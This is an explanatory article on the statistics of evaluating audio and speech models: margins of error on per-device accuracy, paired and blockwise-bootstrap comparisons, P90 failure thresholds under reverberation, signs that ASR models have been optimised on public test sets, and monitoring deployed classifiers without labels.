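A model's score on its worst device is partly due to chance. If a model had a true accuracy of 65% on each of nine devices and was tested on 330 independent clips from each, its lowest score would still be about 61% on average.

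### How much can 330 clips show?

The DCASE development data contain 330 test clips per device. For a share $p$ of correct answers among $n$ independent clips, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With an accuracy of 65%, this is

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{330}} \approx 0.051$$

or about 5 points either way. A difference between two devices contains the random error of both, so its interval is wider by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 7 points either way. If a model scores 65% on one phone and 63% on another, the test can't show which phone suits it better. Reducing the interval for the difference to 2 points either way would take about 4,400 clips per phone.

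Simultaneous recordings allow a more precise comparison, because both phones have recorded the same 330 moments. Some moments are easy and some are hard, whichever phone recorded them. A *paired test* removes this shared variation by counting only the moments on which the results differ:

| | Phone 2 right | Phone 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 right | 200 | 15 |
| Phone 1 wrong | 8 | 107 |

The model is right about 215 clips from phone 1 and 208 from phone 2, a difference of 2.1 points. With $b = 15$ and $c = 8$ for the two kinds of disagreement, the interval for the difference is

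$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 2.1 points, plus or minus 2.8. The interval is less than half as wide as before, but it still includes zero.

*McNemar's test* gives the probability that a fair coin would split the 23 disagreements at least as unevenly as observed. For a split of 15 to 8, that probability is 21%, so the difference could easily be chance. For a split of 17 to 6, a difference of 3.3 points, it would be 3.5%. A paired test on 330 clips can therefore detect a 3.3-point difference, which would be well within the margin of error if the recordings were separate.

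The gain from pairing depends on how often the results on the two phones agree. If the model's mistakes on one phone were independent of its mistakes on the other, about 150 of the 330 results would differ, and pairing would not help.

In the DCASE development data, every clip from a phone or simulated device has a simultaneous recording from device A, but not always one from the other devices. Researchers can therefore pair any device's clips with device A's, but they can pair clips from two phones only where the data includes simultaneous clips from both.

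### Clips that are not independent

These calculations treat each clip as a separate piece of evidence. *Low-complexity acoustic scene classification in DCASE 2022 Challenge* (2022) describes a later version of the data with one-second clips. Cutting 330 ten-second clips this way gives 3,300, and the formula then suggests an interval of only 1.6 points either way. But ten consecutive seconds in one park are nearly the same test ten times. If $m$ clips come from each original and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the interval is wider by a factor of

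$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is 2.3 and the interval is ±3.8 points. Even the ten-second clips aren't fully independent if several come from one longer recording.

Speech has the same problem, because a recogniser that struggles with one sentence from a speaker will often struggle with the next. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, deal with it as follows:

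1. Put all utterances that belong together, such as one person's speech in one meeting, into a block.
2. Draw blocks at random until there are as many as in the original data. The same block can come up more than once.
3. Calculate the difference in WER between the two systems on this sample.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

An ordinary *bootstrap* draws single utterances. In a simulation with 30 utterances per block and a correlation of 0.2, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only 54% of the time. Drawing whole blocks raised this to 95%. On real meetings, drawing whole blocks widened the interval for a 1.80-point improvement from 1.67–1.94 to 1.51–2.09. The wider interval still excluded zero, but the interval for a smaller improvement might not have.

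When the blocks of dependent utterances are unknown, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) estimates them from the data. When two groups of speakers have different recordings, their results can't be paired, so *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) uses the bootstrap to compare the groups' error rates.

Tests of audio language models need the same care when several questions concern one recording. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends grouping related questions and comparing models question by question. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, the correct margin of error can be more than three times the usual one if a model answers the same question repeatedly.

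### Finding where the worst clips start to fail

Testing a recogniser at one level of reverberation shows whether it works in that room, but not how close it is to failing. To measure that, Tay and colleagues increase a distortion step by step and track the *P90*, the error rate that the worst tenth of clips exceed. When they added reverberation to speech for Qwen2-Audio, the overall WER grew gradually, while the P90 rose much faster. The level at which the P90's growth accelerates is what they call the *P90 elbow*. They find it with knee detection, a family of methods for finding a bend in a curve.

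Suppose a recogniser gives these results:

| RT60 | Overall WER | P90 |
|---|---|---|
| No reverberation | 5% | 10% |
| 0.4 seconds | 6% | 12% |
| 0.8 seconds | 7% | 16% |
| 1.2 seconds | 11% | 40% |
| 1.6 seconds | 20% | 80% |

A simple way to find the knee is to draw a straight line between the first and last P90 values and look for the point furthest below it. In the table, that point is at 0.8 seconds, where the line is at 45% and the P90 is 29 points lower. The overall WER has risen by only two points by then. Tay and colleagues suggest using the knee as a limit on the distortion a product accepts, or as a signal to withhold the transcript. A voice assistant in a very reverberant hall could then ask the speaker to come closer instead of guessing what was said.

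With this method, the elbow also depends on the most severe level tested. If the developer adds a level of 2.0 seconds and the recogniser's invented text pushes the P90 to 200%, the elbow moves to 1.2 seconds, even though the results at the milder levels are the same. A fixed limit based on what the product can tolerate avoids this. If that limit is a P90 of 30%, the recogniser fails at 1.2 seconds in either test.

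The P90 also takes more data to estimate than the mean. With 330 clips, only 33 lie above it, and a single mistake in a two-word command gives that clip an error rate of 50%.

### When models learn the test

Public test sets become less useful over time because their recordings, transcripts or speakers can end up in training data, and developers can keep choosing the model versions that score best on them. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, August 2026), from the voice AI company Hume AI, looked for signs of this in 11 publicly available speech recognisers.

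One study used mistakes in the official transcripts of VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament. The transcripts often leave out an audible "thank you" before "Mr President", for example, so a recogniser should lose points for correctly including those words. The study identified likely mistakes by finding places where four recognisers all disagreed with the transcript in the same way. Comparison with human corrections confirmed 93% of them.

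The six recognisers with the lowest WERs, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes in the transcripts. Those with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. The mistakes affected about 3% of the words, so reproducing 30% of them instead of 2% would lower the WER by about 0.8 points, enough to explain much of the gap between the two groups.

The better-scoring recognisers could usually detect the missing words. When the researchers cut a recording down to its opening, most of these recognisers transcribed the "thank you". Cohere Transcribe reproduced 30% of the mistakes on full recordings, but only 6% after the researchers added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end. On new parliamentary speeches from June 2026, it reproduced 12%. Phi-4, however, reproduced about 19% of the mistakes in both old and new speeches, so familiarity with the old recordings can't fully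 explain its result.

In another test, the researchers silenced a spoken number and checked whether the recogniser still wrote it. They then removed a pattern from Cohere's internal features that distinguished VoxPopuli-like audio from other audio. Correct guesses fell from 16 to 8 out of 157. Ten guesses disappeared and two new ones appeared, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Comparing only the totals would have been inconclusive.

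These results don't prove that test recordings leaked into the training data. In one widely used copy of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set, but the six recognisers reproduced no more mistakes for those speakers than for the others. Lebryk and colleagues can't yet say whether the cause is memorised recordings, the choice of model versions or something else.

The finding matters for robustness testing because many tests reuse public speech. VOiCES and *Libri-Adapt* replay LibriSpeech, and WildASR adds distortions to public collections. When Lebryk and colleagues added noise at an SNR of 10 decibels, Canary-Qwen's share of reproduced mistakes fell from 22% to 3%, while Cohere's stayed at 29%. Part of Canary-Qwen's apparent drop in accuracy in noise may therefore come from losing an unfair advantage it had on the clean recordings.

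Lebryk and colleagues recommend private test sets, like FFASR's, and test recordings that differ from the training data in date or speaker. Recordings made after a model's release are safest because they can't have influenced its training.

### Monitoring without labels

After release, a classifier processes recordings from new phones and updated software, and nobody labels them. A simple way to estimate its accuracy is to average its confidence, the probability it gives to each answer. If it is correct for about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, and the same holds at other levels, the average equals the accuracy. With a new microphone, its confidence may no longer match its accuracy in this way, which would make the estimate wrong.

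Take the earlier classifier that labels a recording a metro station if one band exceeds 50 decibels, and a park otherwise. On device A, stations measure 60 decibels and parks 40. Suppose it calculates its confidence from the distance to the threshold:

$$P(\text{park}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(50 - \text{level})/2}}$$

On device A, it is right every time, with a confidence of 99.3%. The table shows what happens on less sensitive phones if half the recordings come from stations:

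| Loss of sensitivity | Level in stations | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 dB | 99.3% | 100% |
| 12 decibels | 48 dB | 87% | 50% |
| 20 decibels | 40 dB | 99.7% | 50% |

A loss of 12 decibels lowers confidence much less than accuracy. A loss of 20 decibels raises confidence above its level on device A, because every station recording now resembles a typical park recording. A system that monitored only confidence would therefore miss the 20-decibel loss.

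Real classifiers can also be confidently wrong. The 2020 DCASE challenge reported each system's *log loss*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the system gave to the correct scene. One system was 72.0% accurate but had a log loss of 3.16, worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving all ten scenes the same probability. Its correct answers each had a probability of at least 10%, so they contributed at most 1.66 to the log loss. On its mistakes, the system must therefore have given the correct scene a typical probability of less than 0.5%.

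That result covers seen and unseen devices together, so it doesn't show that the new devices caused the overconfidence. Casciotti and colleagues' baseline gives more direct evidence that confidence doesn't reliably indicate the recording conditions, since choosing a domain by certainty lowered its accuracy by 11 points.

Checking directly for unfamiliar channels avoids some of these problems. A developer can average the level in each frequency band over a week of recordings and compare it with the training data. In the example, the average is 50 decibels on device A and 30 on the phone that loses 20. A change of place can't explain the whole drop, because device A would still average 40 if someone used it only in parks. A phone that loses 10 decibels would be ambiguous, because its average of 40 could also come from device A used only in parks.

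Developers can also train a classifier to distinguish new recordings from old ones, as Ganin and colleagues describe for estimating domain distance. If it does better than chance on recordings it hasn't seen, the recordings have changed in some way. But recordings from different phones are so easy to tell apart that the classifier will flag many harmless differences. Developers also have to test this detector. The 2025 DCASE task didn't test detection, because it labelled every unseen device "unknown".

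An alarm is therefore a reason to label some recordings, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy has been lost. If accuracy is 65%, a random sample of 100 clips estimates it to within about 9 percentage points either way, which is enough to notice a fall from 90%. The sample has to be random because labeling only low-confidence clips would miss all the station recordings that the classifier now confidently labels as parks.
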